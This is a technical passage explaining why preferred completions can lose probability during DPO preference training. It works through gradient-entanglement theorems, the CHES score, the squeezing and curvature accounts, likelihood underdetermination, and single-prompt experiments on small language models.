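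When completions are one token long and only the hidden state $h$ changes, the margin is $\langle W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}, h\rangle$. A training step therefore adds $C(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$ to $h$, which changes the score of any token $v$ by $C\langle W_v, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$. For example, if training prefers "No" over "Never", "Yes" is the only other token, and $C = 1$, then with the unembeddings below, the hidden state moves by $(1,0) - (2,-1) = (-1,1)$.

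| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (2, −1) | 0.1 | −3 | −2.4 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | 0.3 | +1 | +1.6 |

The average change in score, weighted by probability, is −0.6, and subtracting it from each change gives the last column. The margin grows by 2, which lowers the loss, but "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" more likely. The first coordinate can be read as how negative an answer is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so the step that separates them makes the hidden state less negative, which favours "Yes".

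The same thing can happen with real unembeddings, which have thousands of coordinates. The difference $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$ has a part along $W_{y^+}$ and a part perpendicular to it, which comes entirely from the dispreferred token. Razin and colleagues often found the perpendicular part to be large. A token can then gain probability without resembling the preferred one. Since directions among unembeddings tend to correspond to differences in meaning, the token that gains may well mean the opposite of the preferred one.

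### The theorems for one-token completions

Theorem 1 gives the full change in the preferred token's log-probability when the unembeddings move too. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities of the two ranked tokens and $p_z$ for that of any other token $z$. At any moment of training on a single pair,

$$\Delta\log p^+ \approx C\Big[m - (1 - p^+ + p^-)\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle - \sum_{z} p_z\,\langle W_z, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle\Big]$$

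where the sum runs over the tokens outside the pair and

$$m = (1-p^+)\|W_{y^+}\|^2 + p^-\|W_{y^-}\|^2 + (1 - p^+ + p^-)\|h\|^2$$

The term $m$ is never negative, so it can only push the preferred token's probability up. Similarity between the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens can outweigh it, and so can likely tokens whose unembeddings align with $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, because these can take probability from the preferred token.

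In the example, the parts of $m$ that involve unembeddings add up to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The similarity between "No" and "Never" subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and the competition from "Yes" subtracts another 0.3. The total is −0.4, as in the table.

The remaining part of $m$, with $\|h\|^2$, comes from the movement of the unembeddings, which the example left out, and it can change the result. The three probabilities require a hidden state of about (0.35, 2.14), with a squared norm of 4.69, so this part adds 0.5 × 4.69 = 2.35 and "No" would gain 1.95 overall. But doubling every unembedding and halving the hidden state leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the total becomes −1.6 + 0.59, or about −1.0. Whether displacement occurs therefore depends not only on the probabilities but also on how large the unembeddings are relative to the hidden state, and on how fast training moves each of them.

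Theorem 2 covers the tokens outside the pair:

$$\Delta\log p_z \approx C\big[\langle W_z, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + c\big]$$

The constant $c$ is the same for all of them, so which one gains the most log-probability depends only on the inner product. A token with a probability of one in a million that gains 1.6 in log-probability is still far too unlikely to appear, so the tokens that matter in practice have to be both aligned with the movement and reasonably likely beforehand.

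### Longer completions and the CHES score

When completions have several tokens, the model predicts each token from a different hidden state. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden state from which it predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred completion, and $h^-_{k'}$ the same for the dispreferred one. Theorem 3 keeps the terms of Theorem 1 for the first token at which the completions differ. It also finds that the preferred completion falls further the larger this quantity is:

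$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

The first double sum pairs every position in the preferred completion with every position in the dispreferred one. The second pairs the preferred completion's positions with each other. Each coefficient is the inner product of the prediction errors at the two positions. The prediction error at a position is a vector with 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for every other token, minus the vector of the model's probabilities for all tokens. The coefficients lie between −2 and 2.

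These terms come from the unembeddings, which all positions share. Lowering a dispreferred token's probability at one position changes the unembeddings in proportion to the hidden state there, so it has a similar effect at any other position with a similar hidden state.

Razin and colleagues measured the coefficients in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on two general-purpose preference datasets, and found most of them positive. They therefore replaced every coefficient with 1. The double sums then collapse into inner products of sums, which gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

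$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2, \qquad H^+ = \sum_k h^+_k, \quad H^- = \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}$$

This score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs only a forward pass over the data. In theory, pairs with higher scores will have more displacement. Because the score leaves out the coefficients, the unembedding terms and $m$, a score of zero does not mark the boundary between rising and falling probability.

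The score depends heavily on length. Suppose a preferred completion of two tokens has $H^+ = (2,0)$ and a dispreferred one of four tokens has $H^- = (4,1)$. The score is 8 − 4 = 4. If the longer completion were preferred instead, it would be 8 − 17 = −9. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses in one dataset were positive, so a longer dispreferred completion adds mostly positive terms to the score. To choose training data without favouring certain lengths, Razin and colleagues divide the inner product by the product of the two lengths and the squared norm by the square of the preferred length. The two scores in the example then become 0 and −0.06.

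The theory is less specific about which whole completions gain probability. A further theorem gives the change for any other completion, in terms of its first token's unembedding and its hidden states' similarity to those of the two ranked completions. But the signs of the coefficients are hard to guess for an arbitrary completion. In general, a completion gets an extra push upwards if it begins the same way as the preferred one, and downwards if it begins the same way as the dispreferred one.

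### Pushes from other prompts

Other prompts can also lower a preferred completion and decide what replaces it. For one-token completions, Razin and colleagues show that a pair $(\tilde y^+, \tilde y^-)$ from another prompt $\tilde x$ contributes to the log-probability of $y^+$ at prompt $x$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle\,\big(\mathbb 1[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb 1[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y^+ \mid x)\big)$$

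where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The inner products between prompts' hidden states were all positive in the data they checked.

The contribution is negative if the other prompt's dispreferred token is this prompt's preferred token. It can also be negative when the pairs have no token in common. Suppose that "No" is preferred over "Never" for one prompt, and "Yes" over "Sure" for another. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "Sure" 0.05 at the first prompt, the bracket equals 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25, so training on the second prompt makes "No" less likely at the first. It also makes "Yes" more likely there, by 0.75 on the same scale.

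### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland start from the part of the DPO gradient that lowers the dispreferred completion's probability. They consider a single token $y$ and hold the hidden state fixed, so that only the unembeddings change.

To push $y$ down, the step moves the scores against the gradient of $\log p_y$. The score of $y$ falls by $C'(1 - p_y)$, and the score of every other token $v$ rises by $C'p_v$, where $C'$ is the step size times $\|h\|^2$. Tokens that are already likely therefore get the largest score increases. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains that enlarging the softmax denominator makes a token less likely, and that raising the top token's score enlarges the denominator most.

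The larger denominator then lowers every log-probability. Writing $S = \sum_u p_u^2$, the changes are

$$\Delta\log p_v \approx C'(p_v + p_y - S) \;\;\text{for } v \ne y, \qquad \Delta\log p_y \approx -C'(1 - 2p_y + S)$$

The quantity $S$ is the probability that two independent samples give the same token, so it is near 1 when one token dominates. A token gains only if its probability plus that of the pushed token exceeds $S$. With four tokens and $C' = 1$, the result depends strongly on which token the step pushes down:

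| Probability before | Change in log-probability, pushing the 0.01 token | Change in log-probability, pushing the 0.70 token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.36 |
| 0.09 | −0.44 | +0.25 |
| 0.01 | −1.52 | +0.17 |

When the step pushes down the least likely token, only the top token gains. Its probability rises by about 0.12. The pushed token had only 0.01 to lose, so most of the gain comes from the two tokens in between, although the data contains no ranking of them. When the step pushes down the top token, all the others gain.

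For any distribution and any step size, the pushed token loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens gains probability. The other results are tendencies. If all tokens are equally likely, the others share the lost probability equally. More of the remaining tokens lose probability as the distribution becomes more peaked and the pushed token becomes less likely.

This is a reason to expect problems with off-policy pairs, because a dispreferred completion from another source may well contain tokens to which the model gives low probability, whereas one sampled from the model itself consists mostly of likely tokens. The effect is stronger because language models have peaked distributions over vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. The most likely token at each position gains the lost probability, and a string of such tokens need not be a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest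 that this may be why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

### Where the positive and negative terms cancel

DPO also pushes the preferred completion up, which can cancel the squeezing completely. This happens while the two completions share a prefix, because the model has one distribution for both and its probabilities cancel, as they did for one-token completions with free scores. Let $e_v$ be the vector with 1 for token $v$ and 0 elsewhere. The combined push on the scores is $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, which does not raise the score of any other token.

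Razin and colleagues therefore object that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement. They prove that if the hidden state is fixed and each completion is a single token, the preferred token never becomes less likely during training. Ren and Sutherland accept that the terms cancel when the contexts are identical, but maintain that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. They leave the mixture of the two pressures to future work.

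After the completions diverge, the terms act in different contexts. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the hidden states at one position in each completion, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the model's distributions there, and $t^+$ and $t^-$ the tokens that follow. With fixed hidden states, the scores at the preferred position change by

$$C\big[\|h^+\|^2\,(e_{t^+} - q^+) \;-\; \langle h^+, h^-\rangle\,(e_{t^-} - q^-)\big]$$

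If the hidden states are equal, the distributions are equal too and cancel as before. If the hidden states are orthogonal, the negative term does not affect the preferred completion and squeezes only the distribution in the dispreferred context. Squeezing can lower the preferred completion's probability only if the contexts are similar enough for the negative terms to affect it, and those terms together outweigh the positive one. A longer dispreferred completion can outweigh the positive term because it contributes negative terms at more positions.

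For example, suppose every position has token probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The preferred completion has one token left, which has probability 0.20 and a hidden state with norm 1. The dispreferred completion's remaining tokens are all the token with probability 0.01, and each of their hidden states has an inner product of 0.9 with the preferred token's hidden state. The positive term raises the preferred token's log-probability by 1.14, and each dispreferred token lowers it by 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.30. With one dispreferred token, the preferred token's log-probability still rises by 0.84. With four, it falls by 0.04. With eight, it falls by 1.22, while the log-probability of the most likely token rises by 0.88.

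The 0.33 in this calculation is the coefficient $\alpha^-$ from Theorem 3. So for longer completions, the squeezing effect and the hidden-state term in Theorem 3 are the same mechanism, and the proof that the preferred token's probability cannot fall does not apply to these completions. If the preferred token had been the most likely one, the coefficient would have been −0.17, and every update lowering the dispreferred completion's probability would have raised the preferred token's. The CHES score sets the coefficient to 1 in both cases, so it may overstate the risk for preferred completions made up of the model's most likely tokens.

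### The curvature account

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, follow the negative half of the gradient over successive steps. They make the same assumption of fixed hidden states and track the residual $r = p - e_y$, which is the vector that sets the size and direction of each push. Gradient descent on an ordinary loss shrinks the residual. When the step pushes token $y$ down instead, the residual grows:

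$$r_{\text{new}} \approx (I + C'H)\,r, \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to the scores, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along each eigenvector. Each step multiplies the residual's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by about $1 + C'\lambda$, so the component along the direction of highest curvature grows fastest. Luo and colleagues identify this growth as the source of the squeezing effect.

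For the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the three non-zero eigenvalues are about 0.33, 0.12 and 0.01. The eigenvector for 0.33 is roughly (0.78, −0.61, −0.15, −0.01), so movement along it raises the top token and lowers the others, mainly the second most likely. If the step pushes down the last token, the residual is (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, −0.99), which has a positive component in that direction. With $C' = 1$, that component would grow by a third in one step, while the component with the lowest non-zero curvature would grow by only 1%.

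The first step adds nothing to the squeezing calculation, which produces exactly the same change in probabilities, $Hr$. The account adds that the effect compounds, because each push moves probability to the top token, which enlarges the residual and strengthens the next push. The compounding has a limit because the eigenvalues add up to $1 - S$, so they shrink towards zero as one token takes all the probability. In DPO, the weight $w$ also shrinks as the margin grows.

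Luo and colleagues use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for the same thing. They analyse the positive and negative updates separately, so their analysis doesn't explain why the preferred completion's probability falls when the updates are combined. The analysis is still their reason for trying sharpness-aware training, which adjusts each step for curvature, as a remedy.

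### How the accounts compare

The accounts differ mainly in which parameters they allow to move. A general formula from Ren and Sutherland makes this visible. To first order, a step changes the scores by a matrix $K$ times the push on them, where $K$ records how far a parameter change that raises one token's score also raises another's. If the unembeddings and the hidden state can both move, then at a shared position

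$$K = \|h\|^2 I + WW^\top$$

where $W$ is the matrix whose rows are the unembeddings. The first part comes from moving the unembeddings and treats all tokens alike. The second comes from moving the hidden state and ties together tokens with similar unembeddings. Multiplying $WW^\top$ by DPO's push $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$ gives the inner products of Theorem 2. The squeezing derivation and the curvature account keep only the first part.

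The choice matters even for the pair "No" and "Never". The table below shows the changes in log-probability from each part of $K$ alone, with $C = 1$ and, where the hidden state is fixed, $\|h\|^2 = 1$. "Negative term" means the push against "Never" without the push towards "No".

| Token | Probability | Fixed hidden state, negative term | Fixed hidden state, full step | Moving hidden state, negative term | Moving hidden state, full step |
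|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.6 | +0.24 | +0.50 | −0.66 | −0.40 |
| Never | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1.50 | −3.06 | −2.40 |
| Yes | 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.50 | +2.34 | +1.60 |

With a fixed hidden state, "No" gains probability because it is the most likely token, and "Yes" loses probability. When the hidden state moves, "Yes" gains and "No" loses, even under the negative term alone, so the most likely other token is no longer guaranteed to gain. The squeezing account can be applied using only the probabilities, but it cannot explain why a token with the opposite meaning would gain unless that token was already the most likely. The geometric account can explain this, but applying it requires knowing the unembeddings.

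Fixing the hidden states confines all learning to the output layer, which by Luo and colleagues' count holds only 1.81% of the trainable parameters in Mistral-7B and 4.64% in Pythia-2.8B. Treating the hidden states as free instead ignores that all contexts share the same layers, so a training step that changes one hidden state also changes many others, in ways that depend on the architecture. Razin and colleagues name this as a limit of their theory, and add that the theory describes the change at one instant, not over a whole training run.

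The accounts also differ on which training pairs cause problems. Squeezing is worst when the dispreferred completion is unlikely, which is a reason to sample pairs from the model being trained. CHES is high when the hidden states of the two completions are similar, and two answers by the same model to the same prompt can easily be similar. On-policy pairs may therefore reduce squeezing but still cause displacement because their completions are similar.

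## Theory: what the objective leaves undetermined

The gradient explains how a step can make the preferred completion less likely, but the DPO loss doesn't determine whether it should become less likely. The loss constrains how likely the two completions are relative to each other, but not their combined probability.

### Equal shifts leave the loss unchanged

The loss for a pair depends only on the margin, so adding the same number to both log-probabilities does not change the loss. Suppose the preferred completion starts at −100 and the dispreferred one at −101. Moving them to −95 and −106 widens the margin from 1 to 11, and so does moving them to −120 and −131. The loss is the same in both cases, although the preferred completion becomes more likely in the first and less likely in the second. IPO has the same property, and SimPO has it for average log-probabilities per token.

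Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They add that the weight $w$ goes to zero once the margin is large enough, whatever the two log-probabilities are, so the loss does nothing to raise the probability of a preferred completion after it has fallen.

More preference data does not necessarily determine how probable the ranked completions are. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that any model that minimises the DPO loss can be changed into another minimiser. The probabilities of all the completions ranked for a prompt are multiplied by the same factor, which can be close to zero, and the remaining probability goes to unranked completions in any proportions. The loss fixes the ranked completions' probabilities only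 if comparisons link every possible completion, because those probabilities must then add up to one.

The invariance allows the preferred completion's probability to rise or fall, so it doesn't explain why the probability falls. When completions are one token long and the token scores can change freely, the same loss always raises the preferred token's probability. Guo and colleagues suggest that the fall is due to forgetting, because earlier training made both completions much more likely than meaningless text and nothing in the DPO loss maintains that difference. The gradient conditions are more specific because they identify the pairs for which the probability will fall.

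### Three completions, one of them never ranked

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate the problem with three completions. The reference model gives the dispreferred one a probability of 0.4, the preferred one 0.3, and a third one, which never occurs in the data, also 0.3. In their account, DPO lowers the unnormalised likelihoods of the first two and leaves the third alone, and the third then becomes more probable because the total has shrunk. A softmax model has no such intermediate stage, since its probabilities always add up to one. But the example also works with probabilities alone. All three possible results below make the preferred completion twice as likely as the dispreferred one, so they have the same DPO loss (with $\beta = 1$):

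| | Dispreferred | Preferred | Unseen | Loss | Reward of unseen minus reward of preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | |
| Unseen gains | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 | +1.25 |
| Unseen unchanged | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.44 |
| Unseen loses | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.32 | −1.79 |

The last column comes from the exact solution of the objective behind DPO, in which each completion's probability is its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$. Each result is optimal for some reward. The first is correct if the unseen completion is better than the preferred one by 1.25, and the third if it is worse by 1.79. The data contains no comparison that distinguishes these cases. Im and colleagues propose N-DPO, which penalises changes in the pair's combined probability and so favours the middle result. This is a sensible default,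 but it relies on an assumption about a completion that nobody judged.

The same solution shows when lowering a completion's probability is a mistake. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's own completions, so a completion should gain probability only if its $\exp(r/\beta)$ is above that average, even if it beats the other completion in its pair. If both answers in a pair are poor, the optimal model makes both less likely. This must happen fairly often with on-policy pairs, because two independent samples are both worse than the model's median answer a quarter of the time. If the preferred completion is one of the best answers the model could give, making it less likely is a mistake.

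The example exaggerates how much the third completion can gain when both completions in the pair become less likely, because the pair holds 70% of the probability. A real answer has so little probability that no other text becomes noticeably more likely by receiving it. The shift is noticeable for individual tokens, however. If each of an answer's 200 tokens has probability 0.60 and the answer's log-probability drops by 20, spread evenly, each token's probability falls to 0.54, and the combined probability of the alternatives at each position rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

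### The argument that a fall is expected

*From r to Q* contains the main argument that preferred completions should become less likely. It starts from an identity that holds for any two models:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

So once training has changed the model, the average log-probability of the reference model's own completions must have fallen.

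This alone does not determine how the probabilities of preferred completions change. Suppose there are two completions, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the preferred one to 0.8 and the dispreferred one to 0.2. The log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22, as the identity requires, even though the preferred completion has become more likely.

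The argument therefore also needs the reference model's samples to resemble the preferred completions, as they tend to after supervised fine-tuning on those completions. To see how much depends on the resemblance, write $\rho$ for the distribution of preferred completions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

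The preferred average rises if training brings the model closer to $\rho$ and falls if training takes it further away. It can fall by any amount, but it can rise by at most $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the gap that remains after supervised fine-tuning, which is small if that fine-tuning was good. In the example with two completions, the first is always preferred, so the gap is $\log 2 = 0.69$ before training and 0.22 after. The difference is the +0.47 found above.

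The argument applies to a distribution, not to particular texts. A model can memorise the preferred completions in its training set, and their log-probabilities can rise a lot if they start near −100. The prediction is therefore most reliable for new pairs from the same source.

The experiment in *From r to Q* fits this account. It used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the implicit rewards of both preferred and dispreferred summaries declined while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. But supervised fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also produced displacement in models that had not been through it.

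A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, makes it possible to see an entirely harmless fall. They assume that preferred and dispreferred completions come independently from two distributions, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, and derive the model that minimises the DPO loss over all such pairs:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\rho^+(y \mid x)}{\rho^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

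Suppose only two completions exist. The first makes up 60% of the preferred completions and 40% of the dispreferred ones, and $\beta = 1$. If the reference model matches the dispreferred distribution, DPO raises the first completion's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and the average log-probability of preferred completions rises by 0.08. If the reference model matches the preferred distribution, DPO raises the first completion's probability from 0.6 to 0.77, but the average falls by 0.07. No probability has moved to unranked completions, since there are none. The average falls because it includes the second completion, which becomes less likely but is the preferred one in 40% of the pairs.

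The formula works only if every completion is preferred in some pairs and dispreferred in others. In a typical dataset, with one pair per prompt, the ratio is infinite for the preferred completion, zero for the dispreferred one and undefined for all the others.

So a fall can be expected and harmless, but the KL argument does not show that any particular fall is harmless. The identity holds whether the model has moved from good answers to better ones or to nonsense. *From r to Q* itself warns that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses. The KL divergence in the identity also runs in the opposite direction from the penalty in the original objective, so a large fall can occur with a small penalty. For example, if training moves the two completions from 0.5 each to 0.999 and 0.001, the average log-ratio under the reference model is −2.76, while the penalised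 divergence is only 0.69.

### True and implied winning probabilities

Kim and colleagues compare two winning probabilities for each completion. The true winning probability is the chance that raters prefer the completion to an opponent, averaged over its opponents in the data. The probability implied by the model is the average of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y'))$ over the same opponents $y'$. According to their theorem, a gradient step makes a completion more likely if its true winning probability is higher than the implied one, and less likely if it is lower. If the two are equal, or if the completion never appears in the data, its probability stays the same. A second version of the theorem replaces the true winning probability with the share of recorded comparisons that the completion won.

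All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the implied probability that a completion wins any comparison is 0.5. A completion that wins 80% of its comparisons then becomes more likely until its implied probability of winning reaches 0.8. A completion that beats one opponent and loses to three others becomes less likely from the start, which is another legitimate reason for the preferred completion in a pair to lose probability.

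For a dataset with one pair per prompt, however, the theorem rules out displacement altogether. The preferred completion has won its only comparison, and the implied probability is always below 1, so it should always rise. The theorem is wrong about this because its proof keeps only the effect of each completion's own gradient. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of the log-probability of $y$, and let $\Delta P$ be the true winning probability minus the implied one. The full first-order change is

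$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_{\tilde x,\tilde y} q(\tilde x,\tilde y)\,\Delta P(\tilde x,\tilde y)\,\langle g_y, g_{\tilde y}\rangle$$

where $q$ is how often each prompt and completion occur in the data. The theorem keeps the term in which $\tilde y$ is $y$ itself and drops the rest. For a single pair, $\Delta P$ is $w$ for the preferred completion and $-w$ for the dispreferred one, and the full sum gives back the condition for gradient entanglement. If the gradients have norms 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the theorem's version predicts changes of +1 and −4, where the full sum gives −0.6 and −2.4.

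The dropped terms would vanish if the gradients of different completions were orthogonal. They can't all be orthogonal, because probabilities sum to one and the probability-weighted gradients must therefore sum to zero. For the same reason, the probabilities of completions outside the data also change. Pan and colleagues restate the theorem and conclude that DPO has no signal to promote a good completion that is missing from the data. The loss does lack a term for such a completion, but its probability still changes through the shared parameters and the softmax.

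Kim and colleagues tested the theorem on 64 prompts, with preferred and dispreferred answers from ChatGPT-4o. After one step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely, the dispreferred one less likely, and an unrelated answer hardly changed. A light paraphrase of the preferred answer also became more likely, although it was not in the data. After one step on all the pairs together, many preferred answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similar answers affecting one another across prompts, the effect the dropped terms describe. The theorem still usefully describes the direction in which the data pushes each completion before these side effects.

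### Splitting the DPO loss into two terms

Guo and colleagues rewrite the loss to show where the information about the level goes missing. Take two completions for the same prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that raters prefer the first and $d$ the difference between their implicit rewards. Because $\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d) = d$, the expected DPO loss for this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d) = -\big(p - \tfrac12\big)\,d \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\|\, \sigma(d)\big) + \log 2$$

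The KL term compares a fair coin with a coin that comes up heads with probability $\sigma(d)$. Averaging over pairs whose completions come independently from a distribution $\mu$ gives, up to a constant,

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\|\, \sigma(d)\big)\big]$$

where $s(y)$ is the completion's average winning probability minus one half. The first term, the optimiser, rewards a higher log-probability for completions that win more than half of their comparisons and a lower one for the rest. The second, the regulariser, pulls all implicit rewards towards each other and does not depend on who won.

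If $\mu$ covers every completion, the regulariser is zero only when all implicit rewards are equal, and since probabilities add up to one, the model must then equal the reference model. In practice, DPO evaluates the regulariser only on the recorded pairs. This restricts only the difference in implicit reward within each pair, so the probabilities of both completions can fall together without penalty. Guo and colleagues identify this shortened regulariser as the reason the level is undetermined. The optimiser can't fix the level either, because the scores $s(y)$ average to zero and an equal shift in all implicit rewards cancels out. But the regulariser needs no labels, so it can include completions that nobody ranked.

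They show that, for one choice of settings, this is equivalent to adding comparisons with the unseen completions and recording each as a tie. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, weighting the real comparison and the two ties equally (with $\beta = 1$) leads to a single best model, which assigns 0.567 to the preferred completion, 0.167 to the dispreferred one and 0.266 to the unseen one.

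More generally, if an optimum exists, all unseen completions have the same ratio of optimal to reference probability, 0.89 in this example. Completions with a positive score have a higher ratio and those with a negative score a lower one. When a prompt has only one preferred completion, that completion must become more likely, because if its ratio were 1 or less, every other ratio would be below 1 and the probabilities would not add up to one. When a prompt has several preferred completions, some of them can become less likely.

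The ties are an assumption, just like keeping the pair's combined probability constant. They pull the unseen completion's implicit reward towards the middle of the pair's rewards, which is a mistake if the unseen completion is the best of the three.

Computing the full regulariser would require going through every possible text. Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, instead treats all unseen completions as a single one, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the ranked completions. For answers of realistic length, this single completion has almost all of the probability both before and after training, so the shared ratio is very close to 1. At the optimum, the preferred completion is therefore above its reference probability and the dispreferred one is below, as in the original description of DPO.

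## Experiments on single prompts and selected pairs

The theories differ on which pairs cause displacement and which completions gain the lost probability. They are hard to test in an ordinary training run because thousands of pairs affect the same parameters. Several groups have instead run smaller experiments in which they trained on a single prompt, chose pairs by some measured property, or tracked the probabilities of completions that were not in the data.

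### One-token answers to one prompt

In the simplest of these experiments, Razin and colleagues used prompts that each contained a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing. The answer was one token, such as "Yes", "No", "Sure" or "Never". They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on 1,000 of these prompts for one epoch. Then they picked a prompt at random and took 100 DPO steps on that prompt alone. They did ten runs for each pair of tokens and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

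On average, the preferred token lost between 0.21 and 0.96 in probability, depending on the model and the pair. These figures give the largest fall between any two steps, so they start from the token's peak and not from its probability before DPO. The supplementary results also list the three tokens that had gained most by step 100, and the two measures look quite different:

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall during training | Preferred token's gain from start to step 100 | Largest gainer at step 100 |
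|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.18 | "Yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | not in top three | "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.84 | No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | not in top three | "yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.86 | Sure |

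In OLMo-1B, for example, "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps and then lost most of that gain. In four of the six pairs, the preferred token ended above its starting probability, so comparing only the first and last models would miss the displacement in those pairs. The loss fell at every step, even when the preferred token was losing probability. The experiment shows that displacement requires neither long completions nor competing examples, but it does not show that the preferred token usually ends up less likely than it began.

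The same supplementary results show that the tokens gaining the most probability change during training. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5 in all eight of the stable runs. By step 25 the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers. Llama-3-8B behaved similarly when it learned to prefer "Sure" over "Yes". At step 5, "Maybe", "Perhaps", "No" and "Never" were each among the top gainers in one of five runs, but by step 25 none of them were. By step 100 the largest gainer in every pair was the preferred token or another spelling of it.

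The shift to the opposite meaning was therefore temporary. It is still relevant, because an ordinary run trains on each pair only a few times and may never get past the early phase.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment without supervised fine-tuning, where the largest falls ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, and with IPO, where they ranged from 0.01 to 0.87. Tokens with a different meaning also gained probability in some of these runs, again only early in training. In seven of ten runs that trained Gemma-2B, without supervised fine-tuning, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 at step 5.

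They also checked the geometry behind their explanation. In all six pairs, the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings had a larger part perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding than along it. But the size of the perpendicular part did not predict the size of the fall. The pair where it was most dominant, "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, with a length of 3.14 against 0.16, had the smallest fall of the six.

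### A one-token task in which the preferred answer rose

The results of Yuan and colleagues' sentiment task conflict with this less than they seem to. When GPT-2 small learned to label tweets with a single token, the correct label became more likely, and it became less likely only when further words followed the label. However, Yuan and colleagues tracked the log-probability over the whole run, and most of the preferred tokens in the single-prompt experiment also became more likely by that measure. The tokens also differ. "Positive" and "Negative" had gradients with a negative inner product, which rules out a fall in the correct label's probability under the first-order theory, whereas "No" and "Never" are near-synonyms.

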